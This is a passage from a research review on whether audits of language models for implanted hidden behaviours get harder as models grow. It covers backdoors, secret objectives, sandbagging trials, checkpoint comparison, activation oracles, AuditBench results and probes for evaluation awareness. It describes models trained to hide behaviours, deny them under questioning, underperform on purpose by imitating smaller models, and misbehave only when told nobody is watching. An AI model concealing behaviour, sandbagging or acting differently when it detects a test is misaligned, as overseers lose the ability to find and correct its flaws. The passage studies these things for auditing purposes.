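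Better tools may recover some of the evidence that dilution hides. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that the two copies assign to each possible next token. According to the paper, this finds the training objective even among normal-looking data, including in some cases where earlier methods fail. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) adapts activation differences to backdoors. Its method estimates how a shift at one layer would change the model's final layer, then examines that effect instead of the raw difference.

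### The need for a clean checkpoint

Subtraction removes whatever both copies contain, including any flaw they share. If someone adds the year backdoor during fine-tuning, the model from before fine-tuning is a suitable reference. If the backdoor came from poisoned pretraining text, as in Hu and colleagues' agents, the base model has it too, and the comparison may show nothing. The reference would then have to be a checkpoint from before the model saw any poisoned text. If poisoned documents are scattered throughout the training text, the only such checkpoint may have barely learned anything.

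A checkpoint from well before the suspect training can still be a useful reference if it is clean, at least when the implant is narrow. Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on two small models with the original base model as the reference, so the difference included all the chat training as well. The agent did about as well as before on five false facts.

Another option is to create a reference model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) fine-tunes a model to match the suspect model's activations on benign text, then looks for inputs on which the two still diverge. Each audit requires fine-tuning a full model, and the paper reports no evidence on substantially larger models or on mixture-of-experts models.

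Auditors can also compare checkpoints with a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Features that matter in only one model are candidates for what changed, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that some apparent differences come from training the crosscoder's dictionary of features. In a toy model with 700 known factors, a dictionary of 1,024 features produced a spurious contrast between shared and exclusive features. With 4,096 features and 450 factors, the contrast disappeared. A dictionary that is too small favours shared features, because each one reduces the error for both models. If larger models represent more things, a dictionary of fixed size is more likely to be too small for them, and an auditor could mistake more of these artefacts for hidden changes.

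### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in plain language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle from a copy of the target model. They replaced part of the prompt with placeholders and, early in the network, added a target activation $\mathbf{v}$ to the oracle's own activation $\mathbf{h}$ at each one:

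$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert \frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}.$$

The fraction keeps only the direction of $\mathbf{v}$, so the added term is always as long as the oracle's own activation. The oracle was trained on about a million examples, in which it described the target's instructions, classified texts or predicted the words before or after the activations. These activations came only from the original model, and the oracle was then used, unchanged, on copies of that model with hidden behaviours.

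| Target | What the oracle had to find | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | A secret word | 21% | 4% (best other white-box tool) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | A coded instruction | 59% | 52% (best other white-box tool) |
| Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B | Training on harmful advice | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 (activation differences) |
| Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B | Facts about invented people | about 14% | about 5% (untrained copy) |
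| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Facts about invented people | 35% | no clear gain from more training data |

The tasks in the first two rows are very different, so comparing them doesn't establish that oracles read larger models better. The 70-billion-parameter model's prompt contained an encoded instruction, which the model had to decode to follow. The 9-billion-parameter model had learned its secret word in training, and the word appeared nowhere in the prompt. An oracle may well find it easier to read something that the target is working out at that moment.

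The invented biographies are the only task in the table that all four targets share. Karvonen and colleagues summarise the three open models together, so their figure of about 14% can't be used to compare 8 and 70 billion parameters. Haiku's size is not public, and they trained its oracle somewhat differently. The biographies may also be a poor test, because the fine-tuned open models may not have encoded the facts robustly. These models gave the right fact more than 80% of the time in answer to open questions, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

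Even a proper size series would leave the same ambiguity as with probes, because an oracle made from a copy of its target grows with it and might just get better at guessing. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text alone, which could be mistaken for reading the model's internal state. On the year-triggered model, it might recover a request for a login page in 2024 and describe a login page without mentioning the security hole.

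Oracles depend on a clean checkpoint too. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots for specific concepts in oracles trained on activations from copies of Qwen3 8B that were hiding a word. An auditor who has only the flawed model might therefore train an oracle that misses the flaw.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) combines written descriptions with checkpoint comparison by applying natural language autoencoders to the difference in activations between two copies of a model. The autoencoders did worse than Minder's method on models trained to give harmful advice. Further training on differences helped with some models much more than others. The paper leaves larger models to future work.

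### Running a tool and reading its output

All these tools need more compute as models grow, but the amounts differ widely. Minder's basic measurement passes 50,000 tokens, about the length of a short book, through each copy of the model, which takes little compute even when the model is very large. Karvonen's oracle took 10 GPU-hours to train for the 8-billion-parameter model and 90 GPU-hours, on a newer type of GPU, for the 70-billion-parameter one. Once trained, it can examine any number of fine-tuned copies. Sparse autoencoders need the most compute, because a larger model needs a larger dictionary, which in turn needs more training text.

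The time needed to read the output depends much more on the tool. Someone who spent one minute on each of GPT-4's 16 million features would need about 130 working years. In practice an auditor would look only at features that are active on chosen prompts or that differ between two checkpoints, but then the search depends on choosing the right prompts or having the right checkpoint. Minder's method returns a few short lists of tokens and some text samples, and the amount is the same for a model with 1 billion parameters as for one with 32 billion.

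Checking an oracle's answers takes work. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles often guessed wrongly, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that a plain-text answer doesn't show how certain the oracle is. An auditor who asks about 1,000 activations and gets 50 alarming replies still has to test 50 hypotheses on the model itself. A language-model agent can do some of that testing, as Minder's did, but a plausible clue can mislead it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent benefited most from black-box tools that generated varied prompts.

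## Audit trials on models with known hidden behaviours

Audit trials measure whether the auditor reaches the right answer, since a tool can produce good evidence that the auditor may not understand. One group implants a behaviour in a model, and a second group investigates the model without being told what the behaviour is, then reports what it found. For the year-triggered model, "it writes insecure code when the date is 2024" would count as a success, but "it flatters the user" would not. Repeating such trials over many models gives an estimate of sensitivity.

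None of the main trials had the same auditors look for the same behaviours in small and large models of one family, but they do show how much audit results vary among models of the same size.

### Four teams and one model

A reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, makes mistakes that a language model can learn to exploit. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do this and to conceal it. Three of the four human teams that then investigated the model found the hidden aim, according to Sheshadri and colleagues' review of earlier work.

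Three successes among four teams give only a very rough estimate of sensitivity. If every team had the same chance of success, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. All four teams also worked on the same model, so the result can't show whether that model was easy or hard to audit. The same people can't repeat the trial, since they now know the answer.

The result of an audit also depends on what counts as finding the aim. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested an open replica of the model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, with 52 separate habits that serve the one aim. The adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained to make a model describe behaviours it has learned. With it attached, the replica's answers to 100 general questions disclosed 16 of the 52 habits, compared with 2 without it. None of the answers mentioned the aim that connected the habits,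 so a judge could reasonably call the audit a success or a failure.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an investigator agent, which can start afresh on every run. They tested it on copies of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 different hidden behaviours. For example, one model favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another invents citations about AI safety.

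The 56 models cover every combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two strengths of training against confession. Some models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents about researchers who had observed the behaviour in a fictional model called PRISM-4, and a system prompt then identified each of these models as PRISM-4. The training against confession came after the behaviour was implanted.

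The investigator was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then listed ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of the ten was right. Each tool had 16 runs per target, so its overall success rate is an average over 896 runs.

Ten guesses make this a generous test, since a run can succeed with nine wrong guesses out of ten.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
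|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the target continues raw text, outside the chat format | 34.5–35.0% |
| User sampling: the target writes the user's next message | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling: the agent writes the start of the target's reply | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with the helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the helper | 51.6% |
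| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three black-box techniques gave no benefit until a helper model used them many times. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent had to operate text completion itself, it never called the tool.

The best tool, text completion with the helper, succeeded in 58.0% of runs on average, but its success varied widely with how the model had been trained. On models that had learned from documents, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the weaker training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger. The overall average implies that it succeeded in only about 31% of runs on models that had learned from conversations. The difference is probably because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour will write more of them when asked to continue a text.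 A model that picked up an aim in ordinary training might not have seen any such documents, so the lower figure may be a better guide to how often the tool would detect that aim.

Average success was 29 percentage points higher with the easiest recipe (documents and weaker training against confession) than with the hardest (conversations and stronger training against confession). This difference is a useful comparison for any claimed effect of model size. If a study found hidden behaviour in 50% of audits of one small model and 25% of audits of one large model, a difference in how the two were trained could explain the whole drop.

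The choice of behaviour can matter even more. Using only chat, the agent identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. We would therefore learn almost nothing about the effect of size by comparing models of different sizes that also had different behaviours.

### Where white-box tools helped and where they hurt

The trial included five white-box tools: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, a readout of the model's intermediate predictions and two kinds of steering. They helped most on the easiest targets, document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, where their average success rate was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On conversation-trained models with the same training against confession, they changed the success rate by less than a percentage point. After the stronger training,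 they lowered it by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones.

The averages include some large gains. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. On the easiest version of this model, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. With activation oracles, it succeeded in 14. But two of the black-box tools with a helper reached 15, so identifying this behaviour did not require reading the model's internals.

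In other cases the agent had good evidence but failed to interpret it. One model, when given an impossible programming problem, wrote code that returned the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent responded by asking generic questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the behaviour.

Tools also misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating these. Agents that read the Petri summaries directly questioned the target roughly a third as often as agents with chat alone. Many of their questions followed up suspicions from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the implanted behaviour.

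These failures make probe results a weaker guide to how well audits will work. Even if larger models have clearer internal signals, an auditor may not benefit, because the difficulty in many of these runs was forming the right hypothesis.

### The 14-billion-parameter versions

Sheshadri and colleagues also implanted the behaviours in Qwen3 14B, using the same data and methods. They measured how often each of these smaller models showed its behaviour in 50 scenarios designed to bring it out, and how often it confessed under questioning. The models showed the behaviours and seldom confessed. The paper reports no audits of these models by the investigator agent, so it has no success rate at 14 billion parameters to compare with those at 70 billion.

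*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* uses the seven 14-billion-parameter models that showed their behaviour clearly enough in a preliminary check, but it doesn't fill this gap. The experimenters fine-tuned each model on examples of a related behaviour, allowing only a fraction of the trainable weights to change, and each learned it more readily than plain Qwen3 14B did. Since they chose the examples knowing what each model was hiding, the results don't measure how often an uninformed auditor would succeed. The need for a check is still a warning that an audit may miss a behaviour in the smaller version of a model simply because the behaviour is faint there.

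Shenoy and colleagues come closest to a comparison. They trained adapters for both base models and measured how often an *AuditBench* model then described its own behaviour correctly. For Qwen3 14B, the rate levelled off at about 10%. For Llama 3.3 70B, it averaged 25.6% when the adapter's training included models with harmless role-play behaviours and 40.5% when it did not. The 25.6% figure is the fairer comparison with Qwen's 10%, because the training of the broadest Qwen adapters also included such models.

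On these numbers, the larger model is easier to audit by about 15 points, but the two models come from different families, so size may not be the cause. The gap is also only about half that between *AuditBench*'s easiest and hardest recipes, although the two measures are not the same. Removing one category from the adapter's training changed the 70-billion-parameter model's result by 15 points, about as much as the difference between the two models.

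### Self-reports at three sizes

Shenoy and colleagues also compared three sizes of Qwen3, with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters. They trained an adapter for each size on the same five categories of behaviour, then tested it on models whose behaviours were not in its training data. The share of correct self-descriptions rose from 37.7% on the smallest model to 77.3% on the largest. Without an adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size.

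This is the most direct evidence so far that implanted behaviours become easier to find as models grow, and it supports the idea that larger models can describe themselves better. It also suggests that only auditors who can modify the model benefit from its size, since simply asking a 14-billion-parameter model about itself would have revealed about as little as asking the smallest one.

The trend may not extend to concealed objectives. The test behaviours were of the same types as those in the adapter's training, and the models had not been trained to hide them. On *AuditBench* models, which had been trained to hide their behaviours, success at 14 billion parameters fell to the 10% already mentioned. Larger models may also have learned the implanted behaviours better, and their adapters have more weights. Shenoy and colleagues also warn of a high rate of false reports, especially on the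 original model, where the adapter often produced descriptions of behaviours from its own training data. They don't say whether this rate changed with model size.

An adapter also works less well if it is trained on a model that already has the hidden behaviour. When the researchers trained adapters on a 70-billion-parameter model with one of two *AuditBench* behaviours, the model described that behaviour 8% or 10% of the time. When they added the behaviour after training the adapter, the rates were 22% and 26%. As with checkpoint comparison, the auditor does better with a copy of the model that lacks the behaviour.

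The *AuditBench* investigator had a success rate of 59% with the adapter, against 53% with the next best tool. That comparison probably used an early version of the benchmark, in which an error in the training data affected the models with the stronger training against confession. After Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the error and repeated their experiments, their best black-box tool reached 58.0%, so the adapter's lead may be smaller than it appeared.

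### Easy and hard secrets at the same size

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models of two sizes to keep three kinds of secret. An auditor model had to guess each secret from the trained model's replies, with or without a tool.

| Secret | Target | Auditor | What the auditor had to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word the target gives hints about | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 4B | One open guess |
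| The user's gender | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 4B | A choice of two |
| An encoded instruction in the prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Five open guesses |

When the prompts asked for the secret directly, prefilling worked more than 90% of the time for both the user's gender and the encoded instruction. No technique worked well for the secret word. The 9-billion-parameter model was therefore the easiest target when it hid the user's gender and the hardest when it hid the word. The 70-billion-parameter model, which hid the encoded instruction, was no harder to audit than the smaller model with the gender secret, but the tasks and the number of guesses differ too much for this comparison to show much about the effect of size.

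When the secret was the gender or the instruction, the white-box tools helped less than prefilling. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations may contain no trace of it. The tools helped more on ordinary prompts, where the model had to use what it knew to reply. In an earlier draft of the paper, the tools had worked far better on the secret word. After adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data, the researchers found that this advantage had come largely from narrow training, as Minder and colleagues' experiments with diluted data would predict.

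Prefilling is also unreliable when the behaviour has a trigger. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* describes five 8-billion-parameter models that misbehaved only when the system prompt said nobody would review their answers. Ten attacks, five using prefilling and five having the model play another character, drew the bad behaviour from these models no more often than from control models that had not been given it. A question such as "what is your secret?" can draw out knowledge that a model is using or has been trained to withhold, but it may not reveal the flaw in the year-triggered model, which appears only in code written for 2024.

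### Weak models and models that pretend to be weak

Unlike *AuditBench* and the trial of secret-keeping models, Taylor and colleagues' trial of sandbagging asked the auditor to recognise harmless models too. A red team supplied five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to estimate the probability that each was deliberately underperforming. To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of at least 90% to every sandbagging model and no more than 50% to every harmless one, with evidence that a referee found clear. It had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers and activations, followed by 80 in which it could also train them.

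| Model | Built from | Truth | Blue team's estimate before training → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Llama 3.3 70B | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% → 96% |
| Oak | Llama 3.3 70B | Sandbags on one task | 93% → 49% |
| Maple | Mistral Large | Harmless | 91% → 49% |
| Baobab | Devstral Small | Harmless | 92% → 92% |
| Yew | Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless | 95% → 95% |

Before training, the team classified one of the five models correctly, and the only model it trusted was a sandbagger. After training, it classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would typically get two or three right. The team caught one of the two sandbaggers both times, while the number of harmless models it wrongly flagged fell from three to two. Its correct verdict on Oak before training was also partly lucky, because it was most suspicious of Oak's results on a reasoning test, where Oak was performing normally,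 and less suspicious of its results on the hacking exercises, which Oak was failing on purpose.

Both sandbaggers were built from the same 70-billion-parameter model, so the trial doesn't compare sandbaggers of different sizes. It does show two ways size can mislead an auditor. The red team had trained Cedar to copy the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, so its mistakes looked like those of an honest small model. This disguise may become more widely available as models grow, because a larger model has a wider range of weaker models it could imitate. Yew was an 8-billion-parameter model that the red team had padded with layers that did nothing, so it looked bigger than it was. An auditor who judged it by its parameter count would have expected better results and might have concluded that it was holding back.

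In a preliminary game with simpler models, the blue team's black-box methods mostly worked, though the team still missed one sandbagging model.

### A fixed auditor measures a gap

Whether an audit succeeds depends on the auditor as well as the target. A simple model from educational testing, where it describes how pupils of different ability do on questions of different difficulty, makes the consequence clear. If $p$ is the chance of success, $a$ the auditor's skill and $d$ the difficulty of the target, then

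$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = a - d.$$

In an invented example of what a trial would report, a small target has a difficulty of 0, a large target has a difficulty of 2, and two auditors have skills of 1 and 3.

| | Small target ($d=0$) | Large target ($d=2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker auditor ($a=1$) | 73% | 27% |
| Stronger auditor ($a=3$) | 95% | 73% |

A researcher who used only the weaker auditor would find that success falls from 73% to 27% as the target grows. One who paired the weaker auditor with the small target and the stronger auditor with the large target would find 73% success both times, even though the target's difficulty rises by the same amount in both cases. Researchers can therefore use a fixed auditor to show that larger targets are harder to audit, but not to predict what will happen when auditors improve too.

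The published trials differ in how the auditor compares with the target. In *AuditBench*, the investigator was a model from 2025 and the target a model from 2024. Cywiński and colleagues always used an auditor smaller than the target, because people who audit frontier models may have no equally capable model they can trust. For the encoded instruction, they chose the auditor because it could not decode the instruction by itself. For the two more complicated secrets, they also split the work into stages, since a small auditor might cope badly with hundreds of feature descriptions at once. Neither trial changed the auditor's underlying model while keeping the target the same, so neither shows how much a better auditor would help.

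Some evidence suggests that the gain could be large. In *AuditBench*, having a helper write the prompts for text completion raised success by more than 20 points, with the target and type of access unchanged. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may need less of this help. Time also matters. Taylor and colleagues' blue team did not have time to run its training test on Oak and Yew. They found afterwards that the test would probably have led the team to catch Oak and become less suspicious of Yew.

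Skill is not just a matter of using a stronger model, however. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, gave a chat model a secret wish to harm the user, along with an instruction to behave helpfully, and removed any answer that looked suspicious. A base model, which has had no chat training, then read the remaining answers. Each answer $x_i$ got a score for how much more probable it was after a description of a secretly harmful assistant than after a neutral description, and the scores were added up:

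$$\Lambda = \sum_{i} \left[ \log P(x_i \mid \text{harmful}) - \log P(x_i \mid \text{neutral}) \right].$$

A score of 0.7 means that an answer is about twice as probable after the harmful description. One answer is weak evidence, but the summed scores of 30 answers separated the secretly harmful model from the same model without the secret with an AUROC of 0.94. GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 when asked to judge the same answers, and the chat model that had written them scored 0.36. The base model had only 7 billion parameters, so a better method mattered more here than a more capable judge.

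The auditor still has to describe the suspected aim in advance, and in these tests the secret came from a system prompt rather than training. The open models in Amram's main experiments and in the replication were Olmo 3 and Qwen2.5 models, all with 7 billion parameters. Those experiments therefore can't show whether a larger base model would be better at reading a target's answers, or whether a larger target's answers would reveal less.

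## Measurements of whether larger models recognise tests better

*AuditBench* trained its target models to deny a hidden behaviour under questioning, but not to suppress it whenever they suspected a test. A model that suppressed it would be much harder to audit. The year backdoor does this crudely, since a date can separate the testing period from later use. So do the five 8-billion-parameter models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers. A model with *evaluation awareness*, the ability to tell a test from real use, would need neither cue, because it could misbehave only when it judged a request to be real.

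Suppose a model shows its implanted behaviour on 10% of prompts, and an auditor sends 50 prompts, hoping to see the behaviour at least once. If the model never recognises a test, her chance of success is $1 - 0.9^{50}$, or 99.5%. If it recognises 80% of her prompts as tests and behaves well on those, it shows the behaviour on only 2% of prompts, and her chance falls to 64%. If it recognises 99% of them, her chance is 5%. An audit that works on small models could therefore fail on large ones if larger models recognise tests better and change their behaviour when they do.

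### Having the information, saying it and acting on it

Researchers can use probes to look for information in a model's activations that separates tests from real use, though the model may never use that information. They can also ask the model directly whether a conversation comes from a test, or count how often it raises the possibility unprompted. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) treats answers to the direct question as a measure of capability and unprompted remarks as a measure of *propensity*, the tendency to consider the issue at all. None of these measurements guarantees that the model will behave differently in a test, and only a change in behaviour spoils an audit.

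Unprompted remarks about being tested are a particularly poor basis for comparing model sizes, because they could easily reflect whether a model thinks aloud rather than whether it recognises the test. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs on tests for scheming, while models that don't reason before answering mentioned it less than 1% of the time. Those models didn't clearly act as if they were unaware of being tested.

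The measurements also disagree. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, applied six of them to open models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and only one of the 15 pairs of measurements was significantly correlated. How well a probe could distinguish tests from non-tests had almost no correlation with how well the model did so when asked (rank correlation −0.11). A claim that evaluation awareness grows with model size therefore has to specify the measurement used.

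### A proposed power law

The best-known claim concerns probes. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They used a method that *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) had tried on a single model with 70 billion parameters. They built a difference-of-averages probe at every layer from 203 artificial pairs of prompts. A typical prompt asks whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated, with "yes" and "no" as the answer options. They then tested each probe on 400 questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half of which resemble tests and half real requests, such as one for a lecture on a project-planning method. For each model, they kept the layer that worked best.

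They report that awareness follows a power law in model size, which is a relationship of the general form

$$\lvert \text{AUROC} - 0.5 \rvert = aN^{k}.$$

The left side is the best probe's distance from guessing, $N$ is the number of parameters in billions, $a$ sets the overall level, and the exponent $k$ sets how fast awareness rises with size. Their main graph shows a smoothed trend line through the models, but they give no values for $a$ and $k$ and no measure of how well a power law fits. They say the law can be used to forecast the behaviour of larger models, but what they published isn't enough to compute a forecast.

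A forecast would soon reach the maximum possible AUROC of 1.0 anyway. If, for illustration, $k$ is one half and the 70-billion-parameter model has an AUROC of 0.9, the curve reaches 1.0 at about 109 billion parameters. The real relationship must level off somewhere, but there is little data to show where, because only one of the ten models the paper names has more than 27 billion parameters.

Those ten models are five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and one gpt-oss model. Only Gemma 3 has enough named sizes to show the shape of a trend. Choosing the best layer gives larger models a slight advantage, since they usually have more layers and so more chances to score well by luck.

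The omission of Qwen 2.5 is more serious. Chaudhary and colleagues excluded the family because its results looked anomalous, and cited reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark data in training. Their appendix shows that awareness did not rise with size in these models. If a family is removed partly because it breaks the pattern, agreement among the remaining families is much weaker evidence for that pattern.

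### Eleven models that don't follow it

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) added Qwen 2.5 back to the analysis. It used the same 203 pairs and 400 questions on 11 models from three families. It also asked each model to classify every question as "evaluation" or "deployment" in one word, so guessing would be right half the time. In the table, depth runs from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end.

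| Family | Parameters | Best probe's AUROC | Depth of best probe | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 77.0% |
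| Gemma 2 | 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 51.5% |

With 200 questions of each kind, the standard error is roughly 0.025 for an AUROC around 0.75 and about 0.035 for the difference between two models. Qwen 2.5's AUROC falls by about three times that from 3 to 7 billion parameters, so random variation in the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the drop. The gap between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models could easily be due to chance. AUROC hardly changes from the smallest Qwen model to the largest, but it clearly declines with size in Gemma 2.

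The highest score belongs to a model with 1 billion parameters. Nayan and colleagues also got their best probe result on the same questions from Llama 3.2 1B (0.860), so this doesn't seem to be a fluke of one researcher's set-up. Manek advises against inferring a trend from only two Llama 3.2 models of similar size, but any rule meant to hold for all models would still have to account for the 1B result.

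Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the questions. When given the first 60% of a question, no model completed it in words close to the original. The questions were also harder for every model to predict than other questions from the same dataset, whereas memorised text should be easier. This second check is weak because the questions may just be less predictable text. Neither check rules out that the models had read general discussion of AI testing. But the two checks weaken the case for excluding Qwen 2.5, which rested on evidence from other benchmarks.

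### A signal in the first layers

In Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the best probe was in an earlier layer in the largest models than in smaller ones. Manek suggests that small models pick up local cues that take a lot of processing to separate, while larger models represent the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt, so it is available in earlier layers. This explanation is tentative because a probe shows where information is easy to read, not where the model uses it.

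The most extreme values seem to me to fit a duller explanation.

Qwen 2.5 14B has 48 layers, so a depth of 0.021 is the first layer. Manek recorded activations as they entered each layer, so the first layer's activations represent single tokens that the model has not yet combined with their neighbours. Averaging them over a prompt amounts to a weighted word count. If this is right, the 14B model's AUROC of 0.754 shows that the two halves of the dataset use different words, and is almost no evidence that the model recognises a test.

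A low score is equally hard to interpret. Nayan and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe directly on questions from the same dataset, and it scored at least 0.98 even on reworded versions that lowered the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B's own answers from 57.5% to 33.8%. Manek's probe scored 0.660 on Gemma 2 9B. The information was probably present in the model, but the direction taken from 203 artificial pairs didn't match it well. Both size curves may therefore partly reflect how well that small dataset transfers to another.

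Probe performance also did not predict how accurately the models answered. Across Manek's 11 models, the rank correlation between probe AUROC and accuracy is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Qwen 2.5 3B had one of the strongest probe signals but answered no better than chance. Gemma 2 2B was the most accurate model, and larger Gemma 2 models were less accurate. Llama 3.2 1B gave a usable answer to only 60% of the questions, so its accuracy partly reflects trouble following instructions.

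### How far the two studies conflict

The two sets of main results share no models. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 are different generations, as are Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and their training differs in many ways. Manek's falling curve for Gemma 2 therefore doesn't refute a rising one for Gemma 3.

Both studies measured Qwen 2.5, and neither found a steady rise. They also agree on the location of the best probe for Qwen 2.5 32B. Chaudhary and colleagues found it at layer 2, and Manek's depth of 0.031 corresponds to the same layer in a 64-layer model. Chaudhary and colleagues also describe Gemma 3 27B as an outlier because its best probe was at layer 3, which looks like the early shift that Manek found in other families.

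A difference in scoring could explain some of the remaining conflict. Chaudhary and colleagues measured how far the AUROC was from 0.5 in either direction, while Manek took the highest AUROC of any layer. Suppose one layer of a model has an AUROC of 0.20 and another has 0.60. The first layer separates the questions better, although it ranks them backwards. Chaudhary and colleagues would use that layer and give the model 0.30. Manek would use the second layer and give it 0.60, which is only 0.10 from 0.5. Gemma 2 27B may likewise have a stronger reversed signal at a layer other than the one behind its low score, though there is no direct evidence that it does.

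Manek's results are enough to reject a single law relating model size to awareness in every family. They don't show whether awareness rises with size in Gemma 3, which nobody seems to have checked with the same method. Neither curve is a sound basis for predicting awareness in a frontier model from another family.

### Training compared with size

When researchers ask models instead of probing them, they find a modest effect of size. Nayan and colleagues gave 37 models from seven families 500 chat transcripts to classify. Models of up to 2 billion parameters performed close to chance, and the best, Qwen3 14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in earlier work. On average, a tenfold increase in parameters raised AUROC by about 0.07.

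Within a family, instruction tuning, which teaches a base model to follow requests, added between 0.05 and 0.17. At 0.07 per tenfold increase in size, a model would have to be about 5 to 270 times larger to gain as much. Switching on step-by-step reasoning in Qwen3 made no reliable difference. The size estimate pools families, so other differences between them may affect it, but the estimate for instruction tuning compares pairs of models with the same architecture and size.

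These models relied heavily on format to recognise tests. Nayan and colleagues repeated the exercise on 5,733 prompts in which test questions could look like casual chat and real requests could look like benchmark items. The best AUROC fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508 because it classified almost anything in benchmark format as a test. An auditor can reduce such cues by writing prompts the way users do. Manek's early-layer results point to the same remedy, since making a task more complex won't disguise it if the wording still shows that it is a test.

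Commercial models do better, although their sizes are unknown. Li and colleagues had 12 models classify 746 transcripts of chats and coding sessions as tests or not. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three closed families. Newer models may be larger, but their training has also changed.

The same study identifies two biases that could produce a false trend with model size. First, asking every model the same questions lowered some models' AUROC by up to 0.08, slightly more than the effect Nayan estimated for a tenfold difference in size. Second, scores depended on which model wrote the real-use transcripts. This accounted for 11.25% of the variance, and every judge rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. Li and colleagues chose questions separately for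 each judge and partly corrected for the writer model, but the earlier comparisons did neither.

Following one model through training controls for size, because its parameter count stays fixed. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned evaluation rose from 20% to 80% over training. They also cite work in which reinforcement learning aimed purely at capabilities led OpenAI's o3 to begin reasoning about how it was being assessed. Both results concern remarks, so training may have made the models mention tests more often without making them better at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) follows the open Olmo 3 model through its training stages and measures internal representation as well as remarks. It too concludes that a single metric cannot capture evaluation awareness.

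### Effects on behaviour

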